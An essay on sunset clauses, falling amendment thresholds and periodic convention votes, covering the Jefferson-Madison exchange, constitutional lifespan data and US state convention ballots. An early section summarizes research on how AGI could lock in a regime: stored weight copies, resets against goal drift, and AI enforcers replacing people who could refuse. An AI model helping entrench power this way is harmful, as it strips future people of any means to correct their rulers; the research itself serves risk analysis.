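# Sunset Clauses and Falling Amendment Thresholds as Remedies for Permanent Lock-in

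## Permanent rules and three ways to limit them in time

A sunset clause ends a law, treaty or other rule on a set date unless the people responsible for it renew it. Legislatures have put sunset clauses in tax cuts, surveillance powers and the charters of public agencies. A less common device, the falling amendment threshold, makes a rule easier to change as it ages but sets no end date. A change might need nine votes in ten at the start and only six in ten a generation later. Both devices address an old objection to permanent rules, which is that they bind people who had no part in writing them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after nineteen years for that reason.

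Some people who study advanced AI have taken up the idea again because they worry about lock-in, where nobody can change a rule, a goal or a holder of power for a very long time. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of such AI, proposes that major new laws and institutions lapse after, say, twenty years unless they receive a reauthorization, meaning a decision to continue them.

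Because the definition of lock-in uses the word "can", it is unclear whether it covers a law that a ruler has the power to repeal but never will. The philosopher Toby Ord speaks of lock-in when key aspects of a civilisation have become almost impossible to change, and on that wording the answer depends on whose power to change them counts. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) instead defines the term by what is likely to happen. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was in real doubt beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. In an interview quoted in *What is lock in*, Finnveden said more simply that the property will very probably hold for a very long time. On this definition the ruler's law counts as locked in, which seems right, because the people living under it gain nothing from a power to repeal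 it that the ruler never uses.

### Why AI could make a rule last

So far, governments that meant to last forever have not managed it. *AGI and Lock-in*, the paper by Finnveden and colleagues that started the present debate, lists the usual causes of their fall. Foreign armies defeat them, as happened to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Rulers die, and their successors think differently. Inventions spread new beliefs, as the printing press did for Protestantism. Soldiers or citizens revolt. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove each of these causes.

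The argument begins with how an institution could store its founders' intentions. A written constitution records only a little of what its drafters thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. An AGI could spend a long time with an institution's founders, going over edge cases until it could say how they would want their text applied to almost anything. The institution could then store the whole AGI as a file. Files decay, but the institution can correct errors by comparing copies. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of an accidental flip in a given binary digit, a majority vote among three copies gets the digit wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. The error rate keeps falling exponentially as the number of copies grows. With copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack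 could destroy them all.

Even a perfect file does not guarantee constant behaviour, because a system that governs anything has to learn new facts, and learning might shift its goals. The proposed answer is to keep the original and return to it. When a novel case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy that has had no chance to drift, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a judgment. It can brief several copies with the arguments in different orders and see whether they agree. AI systems doing routine work are frequently reset to a tested state. Those that need a long memory work under supervisors that have learned less and so drifted less. If a line of argument keeps unsettling the copies, the institution can forbid it. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technical progress so that no case arose that the founders had not foreseen.

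Enforcement comes last, and it is where the contrast with human government is sharpest. A coup succeeds when the army or the security forces launch it, or when they could stop it but don't. If AI systems loyal to the founding text replaced those people, nobody would be left to do either. An outside uprising would face overwhelming force and as much surveillance as the regime wanted. Finnveden and colleagues estimated the cost of having one AI watcher for every person. Hardware roughly equal to a human brain rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected the price to fall.

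A rule is AI-enforced when AI systems interpret it and carry it out in place of people who could refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, notes that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make them unnecessary. It asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. Automation could therefore leave room for mutiny, but only if the developer wants an AI that can refuse. A government determined to make its founding text permanent would train its AI systems to obey.

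Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it. They call the parts about storage and defence against outsiders solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal, because they cannot list every possible source of drift. In 2022 they also wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably give an AI system the intended goals. They are most confident that the institution could last millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate could manage that. Leaving alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that even trillions of years is feasible. The case for sunset clauses doesn't depend on such long periods, because even two centuries under a rule that nobody can change would be bad enough.

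The current version of the argument is Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill. He reduces it to four steps that a dominant power could follow if it wanted to fix a constitution for good:

1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the means of enforcement, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police system to obey the constitution and to defer to the AGI in disputes.
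3. Store copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs doing the enforcing still hold to their first goals as they learn.

The last step, MacAskill remarks, would be like calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. Even without a world government, a single country could do this at home, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. The method might also work for private bargains. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* notes that some long-range deals would have to rely on AI for arbitration and enforcement, since ordinary courts would not uphold them.

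Permanence is not bad in itself. Most people would be glad to see a ban on slavery last for ever. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that an institution that no revolt can topple might still let the population change the system by voting. An AI that faithfully enforced a constitution would also enforce its amendment clause. If mutiny, invasion and succession could no longer change the system, change would depend heavily on that clause.

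### Deadlock and capture

Most amendment clauses set an amendment threshold, which is the share of votes or signatures needed to change a rule. Any threshold exposes the rule to one of two failures.

If a change needs 90 votes in a body of 100 members, any 11 members can block it, even if the other 89 want it. In general, where *N* members vote and a change needs *T* votes, *N* − *T* + 1 members can block it. The result is deadlock, in which a needed change fails because too few of those entitled to decide agree. Lowering the threshold to 51 makes deadlock much rarer, but it lets a bare majority rewrite the rule for itself, for example by cancelling the protections of the other 49 or moving the next election to a date that suits it. This is capture, in which a group controls a decision and uses it for its own benefit, against the interest of those the rule is meant to serve. Capture is also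 possible under a high threshold, because if the rule already favours some group of 11, a threshold of 90 lets that group veto any repair.

In *The Federalist 43* (1788), James Madison defended requiring three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment as a middle way between a constitution too easy to change and one whose faults would last forever. With thirteen states, ten had to ratify, so four could block an amendment. Madison criticized unanimity more harshly, arguing that requiring all thirteen states to approve the Constitution before it took effect would have left everyone at the mercy of the "caprice or corruption" of a single state.

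James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock later expressed this balance in economic terms in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They consider a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes he will be on. Let *K* be the number of members, out of *N*, who must agree. *C*(*K*) is the harm he expects from decisions that others take against his interest. It falls as *K* rises and reaches zero at unanimity, when he can veto anything that hurts him. *D*(*K*) is the cost of getting people to agree. It rises with *K*, and steeply near unanimity, because nobody else can replace a member's consent and he can demand a high price for it. The person should choose the *K* that minimizes *C*(*K*) + *D*(*K*). This number depends on the subject, so people will want something close to unanimity for decisions that could strip them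 of their property, while a lower number will do for ordinary public services.

The balance also depends on how far the drafters trust their own work. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is obviously too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft on very hard questions. An article in Lawfare points to the opposite risk, that biased actors may capture such documents or bend them to political ends because they shape what AI models value. Both concerns seem right, and no fixed amendment threshold addresses both for long.

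### Three limits in time

Drafters can let the number of votes needed to repeal a rule change over time, or schedule challenges to the rule instead of leaving its opponents to start every one. Suppose repeal takes 90 votes in a body of 100 members. An old rule with no time limit then stays in force even if 60 members have come to want it gone and 40 still like it.

A sunset clause shifts the burden from a rule's opponents to its supporters. The rule lapses on its expiry date unless it gets enough votes for renewal. If renewal takes 51 votes, the rule's 40 supporters are too few to renew it, even if none of the 60 opponents votes.

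A milder option is to require members to vote at fixed intervals, such as every twenty years, on whether to change the rule. Leaders then can't keep the question off the agenda, which is often how unpopular rules survive. But 60 votes still fall short of the 90 required, so the rule stands unless the drafters set a lower threshold for the periodic vote.

With a falling threshold, the number of votes needed to amend a rule drops over time. If it starts at 90 and drops by five every five years, it reaches 60 after thirty years, and the rule's opponents can then win if one of them puts the motion. A small minority can delay a change for a long time but cannot prevent it for ever. The drawback is that the rule is hardest to amend when it is new and untested, which is when Mowshowitz would want amendment to be easy. If the threshold falls below one half, a minority can also undo what most people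 want.

These devices differ most in their default, meaning what applies if the deadline passes and nobody has acted. A sunset clause ends the rule, whereas a compulsory vote leaves it in force if the members never meet or cannot agree. A falling threshold also leaves the rule in force, but each year of waiting makes the next attempt to amend it easier. Assemblies frequently fail to act because they are busy or divided, or because someone gains from delay, so the default will often decide the outcome.

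Deadlock can therefore still occur under a sunset clause, but it favors those who want the rule to end. If drafters require 90 of 100 votes for renewal, 11 members can end a rule that the other 89 want to keep. That may be tolerable for a tax break, but it could be disastrous for a ban on weapons of mass destruction, one of the rules that Finnveden and colleagues imagine an AI institution preserving.

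The wording of a clause therefore matters a good deal. According to the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, drafters have to settle how long the first period runs, what criteria legislators will use to judge the rule, how many votes an extension takes, and whether an extended rule faces another deadline or becomes permanent. But the wording does not show how a device works in practice. That requires asking, for each case, who may renew the rule, what happens if nobody acts, who gained from the deadline, and whether the rule changed.

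Who may renew a rule matters because people can use power to gain more of it. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, then uses those twenty to gain forty more. If the same people decide on renewal, the deadline may not constrain them much. What happens if nobody acts determines which side has to take action. A deadline can benefit people who never wanted the rule to end. The JOLT Digest warns that legislators may win over a bill's opponents by promising an honest review later, and the political situation may have changed by the time the review is due. Whether the rule changed is the hardest of the four to judge. Members may renew a rule word for word because they still want it, and a rule may expire on paper while the practice it allowed continues.

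## Jefferson and Madison on whether a constitution should expire

The oldest case, a proposal by Thomas Jefferson, never became law. In 1789 Jefferson was the American minister in Paris, where revolutionaries were drafting a constitution for France. He had missed the convention that wrote the American one. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of 6 September, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, a question he believed nobody had raised on either side of the Atlantic. He thought he could prove that it has no such right.

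### The argument from usufruct

Jefferson's proof begins with land and debt and reaches constitutions only near the end. He takes it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have the right to use it and take what it yields without owning it. In his view, the dead have no rights over the earth. When a man dies, his field returns to society, and his child or creditor receives it under society's law, not by natural right. So nobody has a natural right to charge his land with debts that outlive him. Otherwise he could spend several generations' income from the land in his own lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

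Jefferson then extends the argument to society as a whole. A society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, so if no member can bind the land after death, all of them together can't either. He allows that a society may make an heir pay his father's debts, because it can impose the law on both parties. But nothing has that authority over two successive generations, he argues, so they are like two independent nations, with only the law of nature between them.

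Jefferson then extends his argument to constitutions. The living control their own persons, and the earth while they hold it, and government deals only with persons and property. He concludes that a constitution loses its force along with the people who made it, and that to enforce it longer is "an act of force, and not of right". This is the quickest and weakest step in the letter. A constitution may take something from the people who inherit it, as a debt does, but it may also give them courts and elections that they would otherwise have to build.

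### How he reached nineteen years

Jefferson starts his calculation of the expiry date with a simplified model in which a whole generation is born on one day, comes of age together at 21 and dies together 34 years later. Mortality tables gave 34 years as the average remaining life of a person of 21. This generation can borrow for 34 years at age 21, for 33 at 22, and for only one at 54. When it dies, the next generation, just turning 21, takes the land free of any claims on it.

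Real people die and come of age every day, so a generation has no end date. Jefferson therefore held that an act binds only until most of the adults alive when it was made are dead. This term is shorter than 34 years because those adults are of all ages and many are already old. To calculate it, he took a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and lived to those ages. It would have a constant population of 617,703, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of these adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years.

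If births and death rates never change, the number of adults who will still be alive in *t* years equals the number of people who are now older than 21 + *t*. Jefferson's result therefore means that half the adults in the imagined society were older than 39 years and 8 months. The total number of adults is also constant, so when half the original ones have died, people who came of age later make up the other half, and by nineteen years these newcomers are a majority.

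The term therefore depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to 81, adults would be spread evenly between 21 and 81, and half of them would be dead in 30 years. A 19-year term also somewhat favors old laws. If 60% of adults approve a constitution, its surviving supporters fall below half of all adults once a sixth of those supporters have died, which takes about six years at Buffon's death rates. For the rest of the term, the constitution depends on the agreement of people who were never asked to approve it.

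Jefferson's examples were about money. In one, Louis XIV and Louis XV have borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equals the entire rental income of France. Jefferson thought the living French were plainly not obliged to hand their country to the Genoese. In another, Louis XV's generation borrows money to spend on eating and drinking, on condition that it pays nothing for 19 years and its successors then pay about 12½% a year for ever. (That is roughly what 5% becomes if unpaid interest accumulates for 19 years.) Jefferson wanted France to declare in its new constitution that no public debt could run longer than 19 years, which he hoped would make lenders cautious and wars harder to finance. In the United States, he wanted copyrights and patents to last 19 years instead of 14, partly to get people used to the number.

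### Why a power of repeal was not enough

One objection to expiry is that the living can repeal any law they dislike, so a permanent law leaves them as free as a temporary one. Jefferson replied that anyone who offers repeal as an equivalent to expiry has already admitted that the living have a right to expiry. This does not follow, since a critic may think the living are owed only a power of repeal.

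Jefferson's other answer is practical, and much better. He wrote that repeal would be as good as expiry if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. But the people cannot call themselves together, their representation is unequal, and every proposal has to pass various checks. Factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts them, and private interests lead members away from what their constituents need. He thought these obstacles would convince any practical man that a law with a time limit is far easier for people to control than one they have to repeal.

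Jefferson wanted laws to expire unless people renewed them. But a faction that can block the repeal of a bad law can also block the renewal of a good one. His argument supports expiry only where keeping bad laws does more harm than losing good ones, and he didn't try to show that this is true of laws in general.

### Madison's reply

Jefferson's letter took months to reach Madison, who answered it a few days later, on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but had doubts about it. He raised different objections for each of three classes of public acts: the constitution, laws containing promises that the legislature cannot take back (such as a public debt), and ordinary laws.

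For constitutions, Madison did not dispute the theory but objected to its practical effects. If a government expired on a fixed date unless society acted to renew it, there might be an interregnum, a gap in which nobody held lawful authority. Jefferson offers no answer to this in his letter, because on his principle the old constitution loses its force whether or not a new one is ready. The problem is serious, but it arises from letting the old constitution lapse by default, not from setting a deadline. If the old constitution stayed in force until the people adopted a new one, there would be no gap, but those who did well under the old one would have a reason to delay.

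Madison also expected periodic revision to create factions that would not otherwise exist, and to deprive government of the "prejudices in its favor which antiquity inspires". He thought even the most rational government needed some help from such prejudices, but veneration protects a constitution's faults as well as its merits. Modern evidence partly supports him. *Measuring and Manipulating Constitutional Evaluations in the States* reports that Americans' views of the national Constitution reflect the veneration Madison described, while their views of state constitutions depend on legitimacy in Jefferson's sense. So a constitution can apparently do without veneration, at least when it sits under a more venerated one.

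On debts, Madison attacked Jefferson's premise. If the earth is nature's gift to the living, he wrote, the gift covers only the earth in its natural state. Those who enjoy improvements made by the dead owe something for them. A generation may borrow to repel an invader whose conquest would have burdened its descendants for centuries. Madison thought the American debt of 1790 was perhaps mainly for the benefit of posterity, and that nineteen years might be too short to repay such debts. His test was that the living should not owe more than their predecessors advanced to them. Jefferson's example of a Genoese loan that the borrowers spent on food and drink would certainly fail this test, and Madison admitted that few national debts would pass it.

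Madison's argument about improvements defeats the claim that each generation inherits the earth free of all debts, but it does much less to justify a permanent constitution. People who owe something for a drained marsh don't owe obedience to whoever drained it as a result, and their debt ends once they repay it. Madison went further, writing that the living can settle the debt only by carrying out the will of the dead that came with the improvements, but he didn't explain why they couldn't repay it in some other way.

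Madison argued that letting ordinary laws expire would endanger property, since most property rights depend on them. Unless the legislature always passed new acts before the term ran out, these rights would lapse, and people who wanted the old titles back would fight those who wanted to distribute property differently. Jefferson had called repeal a poor safeguard against oppression because of the obstacles to passing legislation. Madison replied that the same obstacles could block renewal, making it a poor safeguard against anarchy.

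The danger would also lower the value of property long before the expiry date. Suppose a field yields $100 a year and the interest rate is 5%. With a permanent title, the field is worth $2,000. If the title lapses in nineteen years and has an even chance of permanent renewal, the field is worth about $1,600. With five years left, it is worth about $1,200. Madison expected this uncertainty to discourage steady work and give the shrewd and enterprising an advantage. He also thought that cancelling all obligations every few years would teach people to take them lightly.

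Madison conceded that his objections to the expiry of ordinary laws might be "merely practical", and drafters can reduce the problems he described. They can let different laws expire in different years, and they can add a grandfathering clause, which lets activities begun under a rule continue after it ends, so that existing owners keep their titles. Jefferson could not have accepted such a clause without a time limit, because he meant his principle to reopen old grants, including entailed estates, church lands, hereditary offices and perpetual monopolies.

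### Tacit consent

Madison saw no escape from these difficulties except the accepted doctrine of tacit consent, under which people agree to established laws unless they actively object. He then argued that Jefferson needed the doctrine too. Majority rule is not a law of nature, Madison thought, because a society could just as well require more than a majority. It binds the minority because people agreed to it, and that first agreement had to be unanimous. But people who took no part in that agreement come of age every day. If their silence can't count as consent, either the whole society must unanimously re-enact every law when new members come of age, or each new member must expressly accept majority rule. Jefferson required neither, yet he let a majority bind everyone for nineteen years, including people who turned 21 the day after the vote.

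This objection defeats Jefferson's proof. If silence binds a young adult for nineteen years, Jefferson needs a further reason why it stops doing so in the twentieth. He could answer that people who came of age after the constitution was adopted are by then a majority. But he has already let silence count as consent, so a majority that has said nothing has also consented.

Jefferson's complaint about repeal still holds, and it limits how far Madison can rely on tacit consent. Silence is good evidence of agreement only where an objection could achieve something. Before the states can vote on an amendment to the US Constitution, two thirds of both houses of Congress must propose it, or two thirds of the states must ask for a convention. Voters who put up with a clause may oppose it but know they lack the votes to change it, so how much their silence proves depends on the amendment threshold.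 Madison acknowledged the "dangerous operation" of the doctrine of tacit consent and hoped that well-designed government would contain it.

Only Madison's replies about improvements and consent challenge the principle itself. They refute the claim that every law expires by natural right, but they do not show that a society would be wrong to choose an expiry date, and Madison did not think they did. He wrote that he would be delighted to see the United States announce the principle as a curb on unjust burdens, though he had little hope of it. The interregnum, factions, lost respect and unsettled property he warned of are practical harms, and their size depends on which rule expires and what happens if nobody acts. They look too great to accept when a whole constitution expires with nothing to replace it.

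### Appeals to the people

Madison had objected to Jefferson's fondness for new conventions before. In a draft constitution for Virginia, Jefferson had proposed that a convention meet whenever two of the three branches of government called for one, each by a two-thirds vote, to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it. *The Federalist 49* (1788), which historians usually attribute to Madison, accepts that the people need a constitutional way to decide on "great and extraordinary occasions", but opposes using it often.

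Part of Madison's case is the argument from veneration, which he would repeat in 1790. He reasons here that people hold an opinion more firmly when they believe many others share it, and more firmly still when it is old. Every appeal to the people implies that the government has some defect, so frequent appeals would wear away veneration for it. A nation of philosophers could do without that veneration, but no such nation exists. The essay also warns against treating the American conventions as typical. The states had written their constitutions during a war, when danger restrained party feeling and the public trusted its leaders. Later conventions would meet in calmer times, with parties already formed.

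*The Federalist 49* gives most weight to the objection that legislators would sit in the convention and judge their own case. Legislators are numerous, live among the voters and have friends and relations everywhere, whereas few people know a judge. If the executive or the courts accused the legislature of taking too much power, the influence that had won legislators their seats would also win them seats in the convention. Even if popular feeling ran against them, passion and party would decide the matter rather than its merits.

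A fixed date answers some of these objections. A convention that meets because nineteen years have passed need not suggest that the government is defective, and the quarrelling branches no longer decide whether to call it. But a fixed date does not change who can be a member, so it makes capture no less likely. If sitting politicians can fill the convention, they control the renewal of the rules that bind them.

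Jefferson returned to the subject at the age of 73, when Samuel Kercheval asked him to support a convention to rewrite Virginia's constitution. He gave his views only in private, fearing that a former president would have too much influence. In the *Letter to Samuel Kercheval* (1816), he mocks people who treat constitutions as too sacred to change, and compares a society that keeps its ancestors' institutions to a man made to wear the coat that fitted him as a boy. But he also says people should tolerate moderate imperfections, since they learn to work around them. He makes a milder proposal than in 1789, that the constitution itself should give the people a "solemn opportunity" to revise it every nineteen or twenty years, so that it can pass from generation to generation with periodic repairs.

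In this version the constitution does not lapse. If the people let the opportunity go by, they presumably keep the constitution they have, which avoids the interregnum Madison warned of. Jefferson's argument about the dead is unchanged. He noted that Virginia's constitution was forty years old and that two thirds of the adults of that time had died. His estimate was too low. If half die in nineteen years, the survivors are all over 40 and die faster, so more than three quarters would be dead in thirty-eight. To address his old worry that the people cannot assemble themselves, he wanted to divide the counties into small wards. Each ward's mayor would call the residents together, take a yes-or-no vote and send the result to the county court. Because officials would have to ask the question, voters would not have to organize to raise it. Virginia's legislators resisted a convention until 1829,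 three years after Jefferson's death. Some American states have since adopted periodic votes of a similar kind.

### How long constitutions last

At first sight, modern data seem to support Jefferson. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, recorded 792 constitutional systems that began in independent states between 1789 and 2006. New ones had replaced 518 of them, governments had formally suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years, and half could be expected to end by age 18. The conclusion of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), puts the predicted life expectancy of a national constitution since 1789 at 19 years and calls Jefferson's number "uncannily prescient".

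The 19-year figure is a prediction from a statistical model, and the average hides very large differences. In *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* (2025), Jones calculated observed mean lifespans of 43 years for Western Europe and North America, 52 for Oceania, and 15 for Latin America and the Caribbean, counting constitutions still in force at their present age. Haiti and the Dominican Republic alone account for about 7% of the world's constitutions. *Book Review* (2009), which describes the book's sample as every constitution written from 1789 to 2005, suggests that the average would probably be somewhat longer without them.

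The match with Jefferson's nineteen years is a coincidence. He based his figure on the deaths of voters, and if constitutions were replaced when their first voters died, the risk of replacement should rise at around nineteen years. According to *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a post by Elkins, the risk peaks at about fifteen years and then declines steadily.

Most constitutions end for reasons that Jefferson would have disliked. He wanted a majority of the living to choose their government, but Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a ruler who wants more power than the text allows, often during a war or some other crisis. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and imposed another that gave him more power and more time in office. A new constitution also doesn't always change how a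 country is ruled. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, but according to Elkins and colleagues its government had stayed authoritarian throughout.

Elkins and colleagues address Jefferson directly, writing that stable democracies cannot function with frequent constitutional turnover "or, at least, have not", with France as one of the few exceptions. They also report that foreign direct investment averaged $1.54 billion a year under constitutions older than 17 years and $0.38 billion under younger ones, as one would expect from Madison's argument about property. But rich and peaceful countries also have less reason to replace their constitutions. The American Bar Foundation's *The Comparative Constitutions Project* (2013) describes the causation as probably running both ways, and Elkins and colleagues do not claim that a constitution's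 long life causes wealth or democracy. They even found some hints that replacing constitutions periodically does good.

The 2007 model has no variable for whether a constitution carried an expiry date. The three scholars also count a change as a replacement only if the people making it bypass the old constitution's amending procedure. A convention's revision of the text on a timetable set by the constitution itself would probably count as an amendment, as South Korea's complete overhauls did. The data show that constitutions rarely last as long as their drafters hope, and that frequent replacement tends to go with bad government. They don't show how a country would fare if it replaced its constitution peacefully every nineteen years, because hardly any country has tried.

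Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend (one standard deviation easier than average) has a 70% chance of reaching the age of fifty, against 13% for one that is hard to amend (one standard deviation harder). People who can change a clause have less need to replace the whole text. Amending a constitution is also much more common than adopting a new one. The Comparative Constitutions Project's update through 2025, announced in *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*, added 74 amendments and only four new constitutions. But rulers can use an easy procedure too. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who faced term limits had them lifted by amendment, and their constitutions survived.

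## State constitutions that ask voters whether to start again

Pennsylvania tried a scheduled review of its constitution in 1783, six years before Jefferson wrote to Madison from Paris. Its 1776 constitution called for voters to elect a Council of Censors every seven years. Philadelphia and each county chose two censors, whatever their population, and the council could sit for at most a year. Its job was to check whether the legislature and the executive had kept to the constitution, whether taxes had been fair, and whether officials had carried out the laws. The censors could demand papers and witnesses, publicly censure officials, order impeachments, and recommend the repeal of laws that broke the constitution.

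A bare majority could do all of this. But two thirds of all the censors elected had to agree to call a convention that could amend the constitution, and the constitution gave nobody else the power to call one. The censors also had to publish their proposed amendments six months before voters elected the convention, so that voters could instruct their delegates.

Pennsylvania was already split between a party that supported the 1776 constitution and one that wanted to replace it. The critics won a majority on the first Council of Censors, but not the two thirds needed to call a convention, which was the only lawful way to amend the constitution. The council still finished its inquiry, and found that the assembly had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, ignored the right to a jury, and interfered in cases that belonged to the courts. In 1789 the critics, who by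 then controlled the assembly, bypassed the council and called a convention themselves. The new constitution of 1790 abolished the council weeks before voters were due to elect a second one.

*The Federalist 50* (1788), which historians also usually attribute to Madison, uses this council as evidence against reviewing constitutions at fixed intervals. It argues that if a review comes soon after a breach of the constitution, the passions behind the breach will also sway the reviewers. If the review comes ten or twenty years later, it is too remote to restrain legislators who want something now, and the damage may be too deeply rooted to undo.

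According to the essay, the most active censors had led the state's parties, and many censors had held office during the seven years under review. Two had been vice-presidents of the state and one had been speaker of the assembly. The same men opposed each other on question after question, even when the questions were trivial or unrelated. The essay reports no known case in which the council's rulings changed what the legislature did. It considers keeping recent office-holders off the council, but predicts that party leaders would control it anyway, through less able men.

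The complaint about membership, familiar from *The Federalist 49*, is a good one, but one council in a bitterly divided state is weak evidence against fixed intervals. Vermont used them for much longer. Its 1777 constitution copied the idea, with thirteen censors elected by the whole state, and barred sitting members of the assembly and the governor's council from serving. Nine censors could call a convention. Voters elected thirteen councils between 1785 and 1869, and ten of them called a convention. The conventions revised the constitution in 1786 and 1793 and added a senate in 1836, though several conventions rejected everything the censors had proposed.

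Vermont's censors eventually proposed their own abolition. By then the system looked slow and old-fashioned, partly because every town had one vote in a convention regardless of size, so small towns could block a widely supported proposal. The convention of 1870 abolished the censors and let the legislature propose amendments once every ten years. Vermont's experience shows that a scheduled review can change a constitution repeatedly without the upheaval Madison feared. It also shows how easily the power to propose changes can pass to the legislature, which the censors were supposed to watch.

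### The automatic convention question

Fourteen states now ask voters directly whether to hold a constitutional convention, a question the censors had decided on voters' behalf. According to Ballotpedia's *Fourteen states require periodic votes on a constitutional convention question*, Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island ask every 10 years, and Michigan asks every 16. Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio and Oklahoma ask every 20, close to the interval Jefferson wanted. concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information* dates New Hampshire's provision to 1792 and Rhode Island's, the most recent, to 1973.

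If voters say no, or if the vote never takes place, the existing constitution stays in force. A yes vote only starts the process. In Michigan, according to Protect MI Constitution's *Vote NO on Proposal 1*, a campaign page against the convention, voters would then have elected 148 delegates, one from each state House and Senate district, to a convention opening on 5 October 2027. The delegates would have written their own rules and had no deadline. At least 90 days after they finished, voters would have accepted or rejected the new text. The details differ in other states, but voters there generally make the final decision too.

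The table gives the results since 1970, mostly from *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* on concon.info, a site run by J.H. Snider, who argues for conventions. The percentages exclude people who voted in the election but skipped the question.

| State | Interval (years) | Share voting yes (%) | Conventions that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 10 | 1970: 50.3; 1972: 35; 1982: 37; 1992: 37; 2002: 28; 2012: 33; 2022: 30 | None |
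| Connecticut | 20 | 1986: 35; 2008: 41 | None |
| Hawaii | 10 | 1976: 74; 1986: 44; 1996: 51; 1998: 37; 2008: 35; 2018: 26 | After the 1976 vote |
| Illinois | 20 | 1988: 25; 2008: 33 | None |
| Iowa | 10 | 1970: 49; 1980: 39; 1990: 27; 2000: 33; 2010: 33; 2020: 30 | None |
| Maryland | 20 | 1970: 44; 1990: 41; 2010: 54 | None |
| Michigan | 16 | 1978: 23; 1994: 28; 2010: 33; 2026: 24.5 (early count) | None |
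| Missouri | 20 | 1982: 30; 2002: 35; 2022: 32 | None |
| Montana | 20 | 1990: 18; 2010: 41 | None |
| New Hampshire | 10 | 1972: 57; 1982: 52; 1992: 49; 2002: 49; 2012: 36; 2022: 34 | After the 1972 and 1982 votes |
| New York | 20 | 1977: 40; 1997: 37; 2017: 17 | None |
| Ohio | 20 | 1972: 38; 1992: 39; 2012: 32 | None |
| Oklahoma | 20 | 1970: 24; no vote since | None |
| Rhode Island | 10 | 1984: 54; 1994: 41; 2004: 48; 2014: 45; 2024: defeated | After the 1984 vote |

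These states have put the question to voters 53 times, counting repeat votes in Alaska and Hawaii. Yes came out ahead seven times, and four conventions followed. Rhode Island's vote in 1984 was the last to produce a convention, and there have been 38 votes since.

The few conventions that met made real changes. Hawaii's 1978 convention proposed 34 amendments, and voters ratified all of them. In 1986, Rhode Island's convention put 14 questions to voters, who approved eight and rejected the rest, including an anti-abortion amendment.

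In the other three cases yes won more votes than no and still failed. Hawaii's 1996 vote was 163,869 to 160,153, a lead of 3,716, but about 45,000 people left the question blank. The state's federation of unions went to court, and the Hawaii Supreme Court held that yes needed a majority of all ballots cast. Under that rule a blank ballot counts as a no, so yes wins only if it leads by more than the number of blanks. Maryland voters rejected a convention in 1990. In 2010 yes led by 146,011 votes, but the legislature read the state constitution as requiring the same kind of majority, and no convention met. According to concon.info, the legislatures in both states exploited vague wording.

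Alaskans voted for a convention by a margin of 439 votes in 1970, but that vote failed for another reason. The ballot's wording could be read as saying that the constitution required a convention. After a lawsuit, the state asked the question again in 1972, and 35% voted yes.

Legislatures can also stop the process by doing nothing. Iowans voted for a convention in the early 1920s, but according to concon.info, their legislature refused to pass the law needed to hold it. Oklahoma's constitution requires the question to go to voters at least once every twenty years, but the legislature last put it on the ballot in 1970. The legislature continued to ignore this requirement even after 52% of voters rejected its 1994 proposal to drop it.

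In August 2026 Oklahoma's governor, Kevin Stitt, ordered a vote for 6 April 2027. According to Ballotpedia, Oklahoma is the only one of the fourteen states where neither the constitution nor a statute assigns a particular official or body to put the question to voters. The state's attorney general said that only the legislature could do so. In September a former legislator, Mark McBride, asked the Oklahoma Supreme Court to stop the vote (KGOU, *Former state lawmaker sues Stitt over call for Oklahoma constitutional convention*, 2026). A compulsory vote evidently needs an official or body with a duty to hold it and a court willing to enforce that duty.

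### Michigan, November 2026

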